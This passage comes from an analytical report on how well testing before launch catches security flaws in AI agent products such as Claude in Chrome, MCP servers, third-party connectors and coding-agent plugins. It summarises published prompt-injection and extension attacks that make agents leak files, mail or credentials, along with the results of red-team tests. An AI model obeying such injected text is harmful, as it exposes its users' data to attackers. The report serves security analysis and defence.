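Anthropic has not published a count of the flaws that pilot users found. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, it supported the decision with results from an internal automated attacker, which combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, comes closest to crediting real use. It describes a growing library of attacks for training Claude, drawn from internal automated attackers, outside red teamers and "real-world monitoring". Some of the attacks from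 monitoring may have come from the pilot, but Anthropic doesn't say how many, or whether any came from real criminals.

The published tests show how the defenses changed. The last four columns give attack success rates with no added safeguards and with the safeguards in place on each of three dates.

| Test | Model | None | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% | No figure | No figure |
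| Automated attacker | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | No figure |
| Automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | No figure |
| Red teamers' newer attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | No figure | 16.7% | No figure |
| Red teamers' newer attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | No figure | No figure | 0% |

In Anthropic's first test, the pilot's safeguards halved the success rate. They made much less difference against the automated attacker, and almost none when it targeted Opus 4.5. The November safeguards did far better in that test but barely helped against stronger attacks supplied by professional red teamers. Of the stronger attacks that reached Opus 4.5, 17.6% succeeded without safeguards and 16.7% with the best ones available in November 2025. Rates from different tests aren't comparable because the tests differ in their attacks, settings and grading.

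Even after nearly four months of limited release, Anthropic had therefore opened the extension to every paid subscriber with defenses that had looked strong against its own attacker but were weak against better attacks. Ordinary subscribers in the limited release were unlikely to encounter such attacks, because few criminals would target so small a group. Anthropic got the better attacks from specialists. In this test, the August 2026 protections stopped every attack against Opus 5 and all but 0.3% of attacks against Claude Fable 5.

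### Flaws outsiders reported in the extension

Researchers outside Anthropic have since disclosed at least six attacks that work through the extension.

| Attack and finder | First dated sign | Lag in days | Days after wide release | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email (Zenity) | Report, Dec 2025 | 127 at most | 13 at most | None when published, Aug 2026 |
| ShadowPrompt, through a website (Koi) | Report, 26 Dec 2025 | 122 at most | 8 at most | 15 Jan 2026 |
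| ClaudeBleed, through another extension (LayerX) | Report, 27 Apr 2026 | 244 at most | 130 at most | Partial, 6 May 2026 |
| Forged click by another extension (Manifold) | Report, 21 May 2026 | 268 at most | 154 at most | None by 14 July 2026 |
| BioShocking, through a false game (LayerX) | Publication, June 2026 | 308 at most | 194 at most | No date |
| BragJack, through another extension | Press report, 22 Sept 2026 | 392 at most | 278 at most | No date |

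ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the forged click all exploited the way the extension identified the source of its instructions. The security company Koi found that any website could send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The extension accepted instructions from any address belonging to claude.ai, and one of those addresses hosted a faulty component from an outside supplier. An attacker could have read the victim's files or sent email in their name. Anthropic fixed the extension 20 days after the report by restricting it to the exact main address. The Hacker News (2026) dates the disclosure to 27 December, but Koi's timeline puts the report on the 26th and Anthropic's confirmation on the 27th.

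That repair stopped a website from using the supplier's component, but other browser extensions could still run code on the main claude.ai page. LayerX showed that even an extension with no special permissions could give Claude instructions this way. According to CyberScoop, a LayerX researcher took private source code from a connected GitHub account and shared files from Google Drive. Anthropic replied the next day that an earlier report already covered the issue and that a fix was coming. The flaw was therefore found before LayerX reported it, but it is not known how long before. The 6 May update added approval steps, but LayerX then got around them.

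Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine preset tasks. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start those tasks by imitating a user's click (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the tasks read the user's mail, calendar or latest document. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, but anyone who had switched on "Act without asking" got no approval prompt. Anthropic closed the report because it was tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined the 7 July version and found the faulty code still there.

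These count as three flaws because the routes differ, but each fix left a narrower form of the same weakness. Anthropic's published tests could not have revealed that weakness because it was in the extension's code, and the tests measured how often Claude obeyed malicious text in web content. The pilot might have exposed the flaws if somebody had examined the extension for ordinary errors, but nobody has published when the errors were introduced, so they may not have existed during the pilot.

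The other findings include prompt injections of the kind Anthropic did test for. Zenity, another security company, showed that a request to summarize recent emails could let an attacker copy the inbox and take over accounts on Slack and X. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Anthropic classed the reports of December 2025 and January 2026 as "informative", and the flaw was still unpatched when Zenity published its findings in August. In BioShocking, LayerX got six AI browsers and extensions to hand over login credentials by presenting the task as a game (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). BragJack also affected agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, according to *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

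### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which sells project management software, opened an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other AI products. A fault in the server could show one organization's data to users at another. Asana found the fault on 4 June, 34 days after opening the server, and the security company UpGuard concludes that it had probably been there from the start.

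The exposed material was limited to what an MCP user had permission to see, which could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), no outside hack caused the exposure, and Asana estimated that it affected about 1,000 customers. Asana took the server offline and corrected the code, then notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after the discovery. The service was down until 17 June. Lyons notes in The Register that Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error.

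Adversa AI, a security vendor, says the server launched as a beta and the flaw was found internally. So even if customers were helping to test the server, the company's own staff found the flaw first. The error was hard for customers to see because an organization whose data leaked would notice nothing, and a user who received a stray task might assume it came from a colleague.

The fault appeared only when at least two organizations shared a server, so testing with a single account would never have revealed it. Real customers met that condition from the first day, but Asana could have tested for the fault earlier by setting up two fictional companies and checking that neither could read the other's files. Finding it in a beta put real customer data at risk. Asana hasn't published how its staff noticed the problem, so it may have taken 34 days because they found it by chance or because a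 scheduled check came late.

### Older software: the Internet Explorer 11 preview

Outsiders sometimes find flaws during a beta but don't report them until after release, as happened with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Researchers could sell or claim credit for flaws in finished software, but few buyers wanted flaws in a preview that might change before release. Researchers therefore held their reports until the final version came out, when every fix required an update for customers.

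From 26 June to 26 July 2013, Microsoft offered up to $11,000 for a serious flaw in the Internet Explorer 11 preview. It paid more than $28,000 to six researchers for 15 flaws. The finished browser came out with Windows 8.1 on 17 October, so Microsoft had 83 days after the offer closed to fix the flaws.

Nobody can tell how many of the 15 reports would have arrived anyway, because Microsoft didn't run a second preview without a bounty for comparison. Still, the bounty gave researchers a reason to report early, and it cost less than $2,000 per flaw on average. The method should also work for AI products, but researchers can't attack an AI agent behind a waitlist until they're invited, whereas anyone could download the Internet Explorer preview and take it apart.

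### Whether AI products have a quiet period

New software often goes some time before anyone publishes a flaw in it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied this in operating systems, servers and ordinary applications, long before the current AI products. In most releases, the time from release to the first published vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. The paper calls this initial period a honeymoon and attributes it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new program, more than to the quality of the code. Code reused from older versions made discovery faster because attackers already knew it.

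The same comparison is possible for a few AI products. Brave found its first flaw in Comet 16 days after launch, and LayerX reported the next new attack route 33 or 34 days later, so Comet had no honeymoon. Antigravity had none either, since researchers reported problems on launch day and the day after. Claude in Chrome did have one by this measure, because the first known report came 97 to 122 days after the pilot opened and the second followed within 25 days.

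Familiarity with earlier attacks explains the fast cases fairly well. A prompt injection that worked on one agent often works on the next with small changes, and Antigravity reused code that researchers had already attacked in Windsurf. The extension's faulty message handling was specific to one product and would have taken time to learn. But Mindgard needed only a day to find a way to make a lasting change to Antigravity's settings, so product-specific flaws don't always take months to find.

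For Claude in Chrome, access may affect when flaws are reported more than familiarity does. Until 24 November 2025, researchers had to get in through a waitlist. After that, anyone who paid for Max could install the extension, and the first known report came 7 to 32 days later. Zenity wrote its first threat analysis, *Claude in Chrome*, after the extension opened to all paid plans in December. The earlier months may have passed without a known report because few capable attackers had access. A vendor that takes a lack of reports as a sign of safety could widen access just before the reports begin.

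These comparisons involve three products, and unpublished reports could change any of them. Clark's team also used publication dates, so part of the honeymoon they measured may have been the delay between a private report and its publication. Discovery or reporting dates are better for comparing AI products with good timelines. By those dates, the six products with a flaw in their first week had almost no quiet period, but that list omits products that nobody managed to break.

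### Choices that decide what a beta catches

Anthropic asked for pilot users whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. These precautions were sensible for an experimental product, but they also kept the pilot away from the conditions in which a flaw would do most harm. A vendor can test some of those conditions by reserving places for security researchers and giving them test accounts with invented mail, files and payments, so that they can attack the risky cases without exposing real customers.

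Those researchers need a reason to report what they find. A bounty that excludes betas repeats the problem Microsoft had in 2013. Bounties normally reward only the first person to report a flaw, which is fair when the vendor then fixes it. If the vendor leaves the flaw open, as Anthropic did after ClaudeBleed, later finders get neither payment nor a fix, and publishing becomes their main way to put pressure on the company.

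Letting finders publish also lets others check a vendor's repairs. LayerX's account showed that the May update was incomplete, and Manifold's gave The Hacker News something specific to look for in July. If beta terms had forbidden publication, customers would have had no independent way to learn that "Act without asking" was risky. A reasonable compromise is to let the finder publish after a fixed delay, whether or not the vendor has finished the repair.

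The length of a beta is only useful when considered with the number of users. In its first 34 days, Claude for Chrome had at most 151,000 days of use, even if every admitted subscriber used it daily (1,000 people for 21 days, then 10,000 for 13). By March 2026, Koi put the extension's users at more than 3 million. If all of them used it on a single day, that day would produce about 20 times as much use as those first 34 days. Extending a small pilot by a month therefore adds little to the chance that a user will encounter a rare fault, although it gives researchers more time to study the product.

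Findings from a beta or preview also have to be able to stop the next stage of release. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone the day after Brave found another attack, and Anthropic extended its Cowork research preview to cheaper plans two days after a public demonstration of file theft. In August 2025, Anthropic said it had vulnerabilities to fix in Claude in Chrome before general availability and wanted attack rates much closer to zero, but it named no threshold that would block a release. The published rates fell before each later announcement, so they may well have influenced the timing.

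Anthropic's general availability post covers prompt injection but omits the reports from LayerX and Manifold. The new version lets Claude approve its own actions by default when a classifier judges them safe and consistent with the user's request. That check depends on the extension correctly identifying the user's request, which the forged click had put in doubt. Anthropic could have delayed the release until a fix for that flaw was confirmed, and published the version number that contained it.

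## Third-party connectors that change after review

Claude in Chrome has one maker, and its release notes date every stage of the launch, but a plugin store or MCP registry has thousands of independent authors. The store opens on one day, each connector joins on another, and its author can add tools at any time afterwards. On 24 June 2026, for example, the security company Zscaler added 122 tools to its Claude connector, so a review on 23 June would not have covered them. If a researcher had found a flaw in one of these tools a week after they were added, the lag would have been seven days from the tool's release but longer from the day the connector joined Claude's directory. Seven days would be the right figure because the new tool would be the part needing repair.

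Many registries link to software hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries, four of which mainly list software this way. They found that registries vetted submissions weakly and didn't keep checking who owned the linked code. If an author deletes or renames an account, someone else may be able to claim the old name, and the listing then links to that person's code. The desktop programs that Li and Gao examined, such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, can load a server's new tool descriptions when they restart.

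### How often connectors change

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors for both products from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In those six weeks, 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed in some way. Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline of *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, published on the Russian news site SecurityLab, that a third of the connectors had changed their permissions. That is wrong because the 37% includes all changes, even reworded tool descriptions.

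| Change to connectors already in use | Count |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Tools with a rewritten description | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth permissions requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the addresses they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |
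| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

The connector for Brex, a finance company, requested 16 of the 86 new permissions, so fewer than 86 connectors, or less than 3.4%, requested more access.

A connector can become more powerful without new permissions. If a user's Google Drive token already allows editing but the connector offers only tools for reading, its author can add a tool that deletes files, and the old token will still work. A wider permission normally requires the user's consent again, but a new tool within the old permission doesn't. PromptArmor found that changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent. During its study, a Google Drive connector grew from 35 tools to 47, and the number marked as destructive rose from 9 to 16.

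The 37% probably understates how often an established connector changes. The two directories together listed 1,442 connectors at the start of PromptArmor's charts and 2,468 at the end, so many of the 2,517 apparently arrived partway through and had less than six weeks to change. However, PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and it didn't show that any of the 931 connectors had become exploitable. Most of the new tools are presumably features customers wanted, and a change means only that an earlier review may no longer apply.

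The study could count only changes visible from outside. A hosted connector runs on its author's server, where the author can rewrite the code behind a tool without changing the tool's name or description. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. An author could add such a service, or switch to another, without changing the tool list that a reviewer had approved.

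The company that runs the AI product can also change what its connectors do. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's release notes of 1 December, Microsoft 365 Copilot's connectors can now create, change and delete content in outside services, which they could previously only read. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool. An office that approved these connectors in November because they were read-only now needs to review them again.

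### Plugin4Shell: replacing an approved plugin

When a plugin runs on the user's own computer, a store can guard against unreviewed changes by *pinning* it. A reviewer approves one snapshot of the code, and the store records its 40-character identifier. A coding agent that installs the plugin should then get that snapshot, even if the author has since published a newer version.

In May 2026 the security company AIR found that four coding agents requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, explains that whoever controlled the repository where the plugin's code is kept could make an agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. This could happen even if the store's review had been flawless. The attacker could be the plugin's author, or someone who had stolen the author's account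 or taken over the repository. Their code then had the same access to files and company systems as the employee using the agent, who didn't have to click on anything.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released 16 June 2026 |
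| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified it on 12 August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | As of 27 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it for most users | Google confirmed this on 4 August 2026 |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw can be fixed with one line of code that compares the code received with the pin and stops if they differ. A competent tester can find this kind of ordinary software error before release, yet four companies missed it. GitHub's documentation even said that later changes to the repository could not affect pinned plugins. A tester who tried to disprove this would have had a good chance of finding the flaw.

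The flaw was discovered in all four agents on the same date, but their discovery lags differ because each should be counted from the day that agent first installed pinned plugins. Gemini CLI launched on 25 June 2025, so its lag is at most 340 days and probably less. Claude Code's release notes for the repaired version don't mention the repair. The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Without AIR's post, outsiders would have had almost no evidence for dating the flaw.

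AIR sells its own marketplace and stresses that its customers weren't affected. It also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's earlier description of hijacked registry listings. But the fixes in Claude Code and Codex support its main finding.

### Anthropic's Git server

Pinning also prevents a plugin from receiving fixes. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. The server didn't check whether the folders a model named were allowed, and it passed on some other inputs unchecked. Text that the model read, such as a project's introductory file, could therefore lead it to read or delete files elsewhere on the computer. If the user also ran Anthropic's server for writing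 files, an attacker could run code.

Cyata, a security company, reported the first findings on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked the report as merely informative the next day. Cyata kept looking for more serious consequences and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and published three CVEs on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. MCP dates from November 2024, so the lag between release and the first report is at most 235 days.

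The fixes came in more than one version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists version 2025.9.25 as the fix for one flaw, which Anthropic resolved by removing the faulty tool. If the version number is its release date, that fix was available 83 days before the public notice. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version for a second flaw, and Cyata tells users to install 2025.12.18 or later. A company that had reviewed and pinned version 2025.9.25 would have had only one of the three fixes.

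An official server was therefore not guaranteed to be secure. In 2023, Salt Labs had found flaws in plugins by small outside developers, but here the company that designed the standard had made similar mistakes in a server that others could use as an example. The company's first response to the report also resembled its handling of Rehberger's report about Claude's chat product.

### What the CVE records can date

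*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) presents a dataset of MCP security flaws drawn from the public CVE database. A search for records mentioning MCP between January 2025 and February 2026 returned 119 results, but most were irrelevant because the abbreviation has other meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 119 |
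| Without duplicates, reserved numbers and rejected records | 108 |
| Without other meanings of MCP | 36 |
| Without records that mention MCP only in passing | 28 |
| Without incomplete or unconfirmed records | 24 |

Two researchers rechecked 30 of the excluded records and agreed 96.7% of the time. Of the 24 flaws that remained, He and colleagues rate 14 as critical and 7 as high. In 18 cases, software had passed on an input without checking it properly. All six flaws they studied in detail were of well-known types, so the software's developers could have tested for them before release.

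The severity figures depend on who rates the flaws. He and colleagues class all three Git server flaws as critical. GitLab rates the first as high, with a score of 8.8 out of 10, INCIBE rates the second as medium, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists the third as medium. GitLab uses an older version of the scoring system than the other two. Using these three ratings instead lowers the number of critical or high flaws from 21 to 19.

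The dates are a bigger problem. The chart of disclosures over time shows 14 records in January 2025, seven in January 2026 and only three in between. Twenty of the 24 records gave only a year, and the software dated each of those 1 January. He and colleagues warn that this explains the first peak, but they describe the second as a burst of disclosures, even though at least six of its seven records were also put there by default. The three records between the peaks must have had a month, which leaves only one other record with a date more precise than a year.

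The Git server's CVEs are further evidence that the chart is unreliable. All three were published in December 2025, but the chart has only two records for that month. So the dataset can't show whether researchers found more MCP flaws in one month than in another. Exact publication dates wouldn't settle this either, because the Git server's flaws took nearly half a year to be published.

Five of the 24 flaws were in software development kits, shared code that developers use to build their own servers and clients. When someone finds a flaw in a kit, every server that uses the affected part needs an update, including servers that passed a review and whose own code hasn't changed since.

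### A scan of live servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live MCP servers. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including registries and internet-wide scanners, and confirmed 640 public servers. Padilla then examined 414 of them using an automated tool with 34 test modules, checked the most serious results by hand, and reported 68 vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when the paper was written.

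Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth login, but some of these relied on an API key or a fixed token instead. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. The sample also leaned towards open servers because Padilla excluded those that rejected every initial request. However, an earlier scan of 7,973 servers by Zhou and colleagues, which Padilla cites, also found that most lacked OAuth, so the general finding is probably right even if 91.8% is too high.

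Three days after the 21 July scan, 193 of those 464 servers (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. Some may have been short-lived tests, and others may have been restarting or running on a laptop that was switched off. The scan of 24 July was the last, so the study doesn't show how many came back. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical (22%) stopped responding, so critical servers were more likely than the rest to stay online.

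This turnover makes the discovery lag hard to calculate. If a server returns at a new address with the same code, it appears to have become public later than it did. If a vulnerable server disappears after a report, it may have been repaired, closed or moved, and a scan doesn't show which.

The 640 servers are about 3% of the roughly 21,000 that the scanning company Censys counted in May 2026. Padilla worked alone and couldn't reach servers that run only on a user's computer, such as Anthropic's Git server. The scan shows that many public servers are poorly protected, but it can't give a reliable rate for all MCP servers.

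### What a store review can certify

A reviewer can certify what a connector contained on the day of the review. How long that certification remains useful depends on where the code runs and who can change it.

| What the reviewer checks | What one review can establish | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Code of an installed plugin | Whether one snapshot has the errors tested for | At each update, or when someone finds a flaw in shared code |
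| Whether the agent installs the pinned code | Whether one version of the agent does so | When the agent's installer changes |
| Tools and permissions | What the connector offers that day | Whenever either changes |
| Code behind a hosted connector | How it behaves in the reviewer's tests | At regular intervals, even if nothing visible has changed |
| Control of the code or server address | Who controls it that day | Before each update, and at regular intervals |

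Some of the first checks can be automatic. Li and Gao's tool for screening servers before installation flagged 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. Other checks need a more realistic setup. The fault in Asana's server appeared only when two organizations used it, so a reviewer with one test account would have missed it.

A store could not easily repeat a full review after every change, because existing connectors gained about 40 tools a day in PromptArmor's study. Only 21 read-only connectors gained the ability to write, about one every two days. A store could suspend new tools that let a read-only connector write until a person had approved them, and let harmless changes through after an automatic comparison. OpenAI already labels which actions can delete or overwrite data, so it has much of the information it would need.

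This would delay some useful features and still miss changes to the code behind an existing tool. For hosted connectors, the AI product can limit the damage by requiring the user's approval for destructive actions. The outside service can also limit it by issuing a read-only token, which can't be used to delete files even if the connector's tools later change.

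## Estimating what share of flaws is found before launch

Customers might reasonably ask a vendor what share of a product's flaws its testers caught before launch. The share is simple to define:

share = flaws found before first public access ÷ all flaws found up to a stated day

None of the vendors discussed so far has published both numbers for a tool integration, so outsiders can't calculate the share for any of these products. The closest published figures are for two web browsers, where 40% to 51% of security reports concerned only development versions. Those figures measure something slightly different, as explained below.

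The stated day matters because the share falls over time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Counting up to | Found before launch | Found since launch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after launch | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| One year after launch | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The testing was equally good in both rows. The number of flaws found before launch can't grow once a product has launched, so every flaw found afterward lowers the share. A vendor that reports its share after a month will usually have a higher figure than one that waits a year, so two products are comparable only at the same time since launch.

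A product with a high share can still be unsafe. Suppose testers find 80 of the 100 flaws in a carelessly built product before launch and 5 of the 10 in a carefully built one, and outsiders eventually find the rest. The shares are 80% and 50%, but customers of the first product were exposed to 20 flaws and customers of the second to 5.

Estimates of how well pre-launch testing worked should also exclude flaws introduced by later updates, though estimates of customers' exposure should include them. Few disclosures include the date the faulty code first appeared, so outsiders can rarely distinguish these flaws from those present at launch.

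### Which way each distortion pushes the share

Anyone who calculated the share from public records would miss flaws on both sides of the launch.

| Distortion | Effect on the share |
|---|---|
| The vendor fixes flaws before launch and says nothing | Too low |
| Testers or finders sign confidentiality agreements | Too low if they cover findings before launch, too high if they cover later ones |
| The vendor closes valid reports after launch as not applicable | Too high |
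| The vendor pays bounties but no CVE appears | Too high, if the count uses CVEs |
| Researchers rush to a new product in launch week | Lower at first, with less effect later |
| Many more people search after release | Lower |
| One weakness counts several times | Too low if the repeats come after launch, too high if they come before |

Silent fixes could greatly distort the estimate. If the vendor in the invented example published only 2 of its 20 early findings, the share calculated from public findings after a month would be 2 out of 7, or 29%, instead of the true 80%.

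Counting CVEs understates the share of flaws found before launch. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise against assigning a CVE to a flaw in a product that has never been publicly available. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria*, the policy of one organization that assigns CVEs, requires the flaw to be in released software, not just a development branch. The early findings in a CVE count will therefore be mostly flaws that were still present at release, like the ones Claude Cowork and Antigravity inherited. A vendor that fixed everything its testers found before launch would get a share of about zero.

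Confidentiality agreements can hide flaws found before or after launch. OpenAI withheld what outside testers found in ChatGPT agent before launch, which lowers the pre-launch share estimated from public findings. Agreements with bounty hunters usually hide flaws found after launch, which raises it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that pay for ways to make a model help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose their findings, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Its newer programme for cyberattack-related jailbreaks lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. These programmes cover misuse of the model by its own user, so they don't show how many integration flaws similar confidentiality terms might be hiding.

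Attention during launch week mostly affects how soon flaws are found. If 50 researchers attack a famous product in its first week and nobody looks at an obscure one for six months, the share of known flaws found before launch will be much lower for the famous product after a month, even if both were tested equally well before launch. The gap may close later, but only if somebody attacks the obscure product as hard.

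### Reports that never enter the count

A flaw can also go uncounted because its finder has nowhere to report it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found no reporting channel at 96 of 264 AI vendors (36%), and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. The version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, has the same main percentages.

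The 36% overstates the problem of missing channels for the products in this report. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models lacked one, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. For the large AI companies, which reports they accept matters more. Of the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 10 covered prompt injection and 4 excluded it. Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws, not just prompt injection, included that the model was behaving as expected, the finder had shown no real impact, or the result wasn't reproducible. The last reason could exclude serious attacks such as CAISI's against ChatGPT agent, which worked only about half the time.

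Written policies are an imperfect guide to what vendors do. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that could run an attacker's code. Anthropic and Google closed reports that they later reopened or accepted. If a vendor logs a weakness when its own testers find it but rejects similar reports from outsiders, its calculated share of flaws found before launch will be too high. With 20 flaws found before launch and 20 after, rejecting 8 of the later ones raises the calculated share from 50% to 63%.

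Some flaws go uncounted even though the vendor accepted the report and paid for it. In 2026, Aonan Guan disclosed a prompt injection attack on three agents that work with code on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text that an outsider left on GitHub could make the agents reveal credentials. Two Johns Hopkins researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, helped Guan, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

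According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid bounties, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, rated the flaw critical, paid $100 in November and updated the security notes in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first said the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack, then paid $500 in March. An estimate based on CVEs would miss all three flaws, although a count of bounties would include them.

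The current CVE rules, in force since 25 August 2026, seem to favor publishing cases like these. Under these rules, organizations that assign CVEs should disclose a flaw if people other than the vendor need to act, and users with an old version of these tools had to update. The rules also forbid refusing a CVE solely because the product uses AI. But they advise against treating a way around an "inherently imperfect" protection as a vulnerability, and a vendor could argue that every filter against prompt injection is imperfect in this way. That argument is weaker when the attack ends in stolen credentials, a kind of harm that CVEs normally cover.

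### One weakness or several

Even with a complete record, the share depends on what counts as one flaw. Perplexity's Comet is a good test case because outside researchers published findings from before and after its launch. Trail of Bits built five working attacks before the public first had access. Brave and LayerX found three more between then and its wide release.

| What counts as one flaw | Before launch | After launch | Share |
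|---|---|---|---|
| Each working attack | 5 | 3 | 63% |
| Each combination of route and consequence | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Each underlying weakness, if all eight attacks share one | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The second row follows this report's own rule and counts the five early attacks as one, because they all went from a page summary to the user's Gmail. The third row assumes that every attack worked because Comet didn't separate outside text from the user's request. Perplexity reportedly saw no security impact in LayerX's finding, and leaving it out would raise the first figure to 71%. None of these figures is the real share for Comet, because Perplexity hasn't published what its own staff found.

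Flaws shared by several companies raise the same difficulty. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces at least ten CVEs to one choice in how MCP starts servers on a user's computer, which could let an attacker run commands. Anthropic called the behavior intended and said developers were responsible for checking the input. The weakness therefore counts as one flaw by cause, at least ten by CVE, and none by Anthropic's account.

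Under the CVE rules, the count in such cases is meant to depend on whether the shared design can be used safely. If it can, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE; otherwise, the design gets a single one. Anthropic's position implies that the design can be used safely. Either way of counting is defensible, but shares calculated in different ways can't be compared.

### What two browsers published

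Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, have kept much more complete public records of security flaws than any AI product discussed here. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected security reports from both projects up to September 2022. They separated reports about stable releases, which ordinary people use, from those about development releases, which are used mainly by testers and bug hunters.

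| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about development releases only | 5,325 | 3,064 |
| Reports about stable releases | 8,152 | 3,002 |
| Development reports as a share of both | 40% | 51% |
| Outside reporters, development releases | 198 | 285 |
| Outside reporters, stable releases | 1,297 | 413 |

Anyone could download these development releases, so the 40% and 51% are closer to the share found before wide release than to the share found before first public access. Both figures include repeat reports of the same flaw. The Chromium figure excludes reports that affected both kinds of release and the many reports with no release information. For Firefox, Atefi and colleagues counted a report as stable only if it appeared in Mozilla's security advisories, which may make 51% too high.

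A low share of flaws found before launch might mean that testers missed a lot, or that many more people looked later. More than six times as many outside reporters reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases as in its development releases, though the difference was much smaller for Firefox. The imbalance is probably even larger for an AI agent that only a few invited testers can reach before launch.

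Better tools for finding flaws also raise or lower the share, depending on which version is counted. Willison reports that PostgreSQL 19, the 2026 version of a widely used database, came out two months late, mainly because its developers had to handle a flurry of flaws reported with the help of AI. If such a flaw was in both PostgreSQL 18 and the unreleased version 19, it counts as found after release for version 18 and before release for version 19.

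### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

So far, the share has included only flaws that somebody found. If nobody attacks a product after launch, its share is 100% even if its testers found only one flaw. A better denominator would also include the flaws that are still hidden, and a standard method estimates their number from two separate searches.

The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, then take a second sample. The fewer tagged animals in the second sample, the larger the population probably is. Software inspectors adapted the method by treating each inspector's list of defects as a sample.

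Suppose two teams test the same build of an agent product separately. The first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team has therefore found a third of the first team's flaws. If it found a third of all the flaws in the build, its 10 are a third of 30:

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws out of an estimated 30, so about 12 remain unfound. The share found before launch is about 60%. Unlike the earlier share, this one won't fall just because outsiders find more of the remaining 12.

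The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the numbers are small. Chapman's version corrects for this:

(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 27.6

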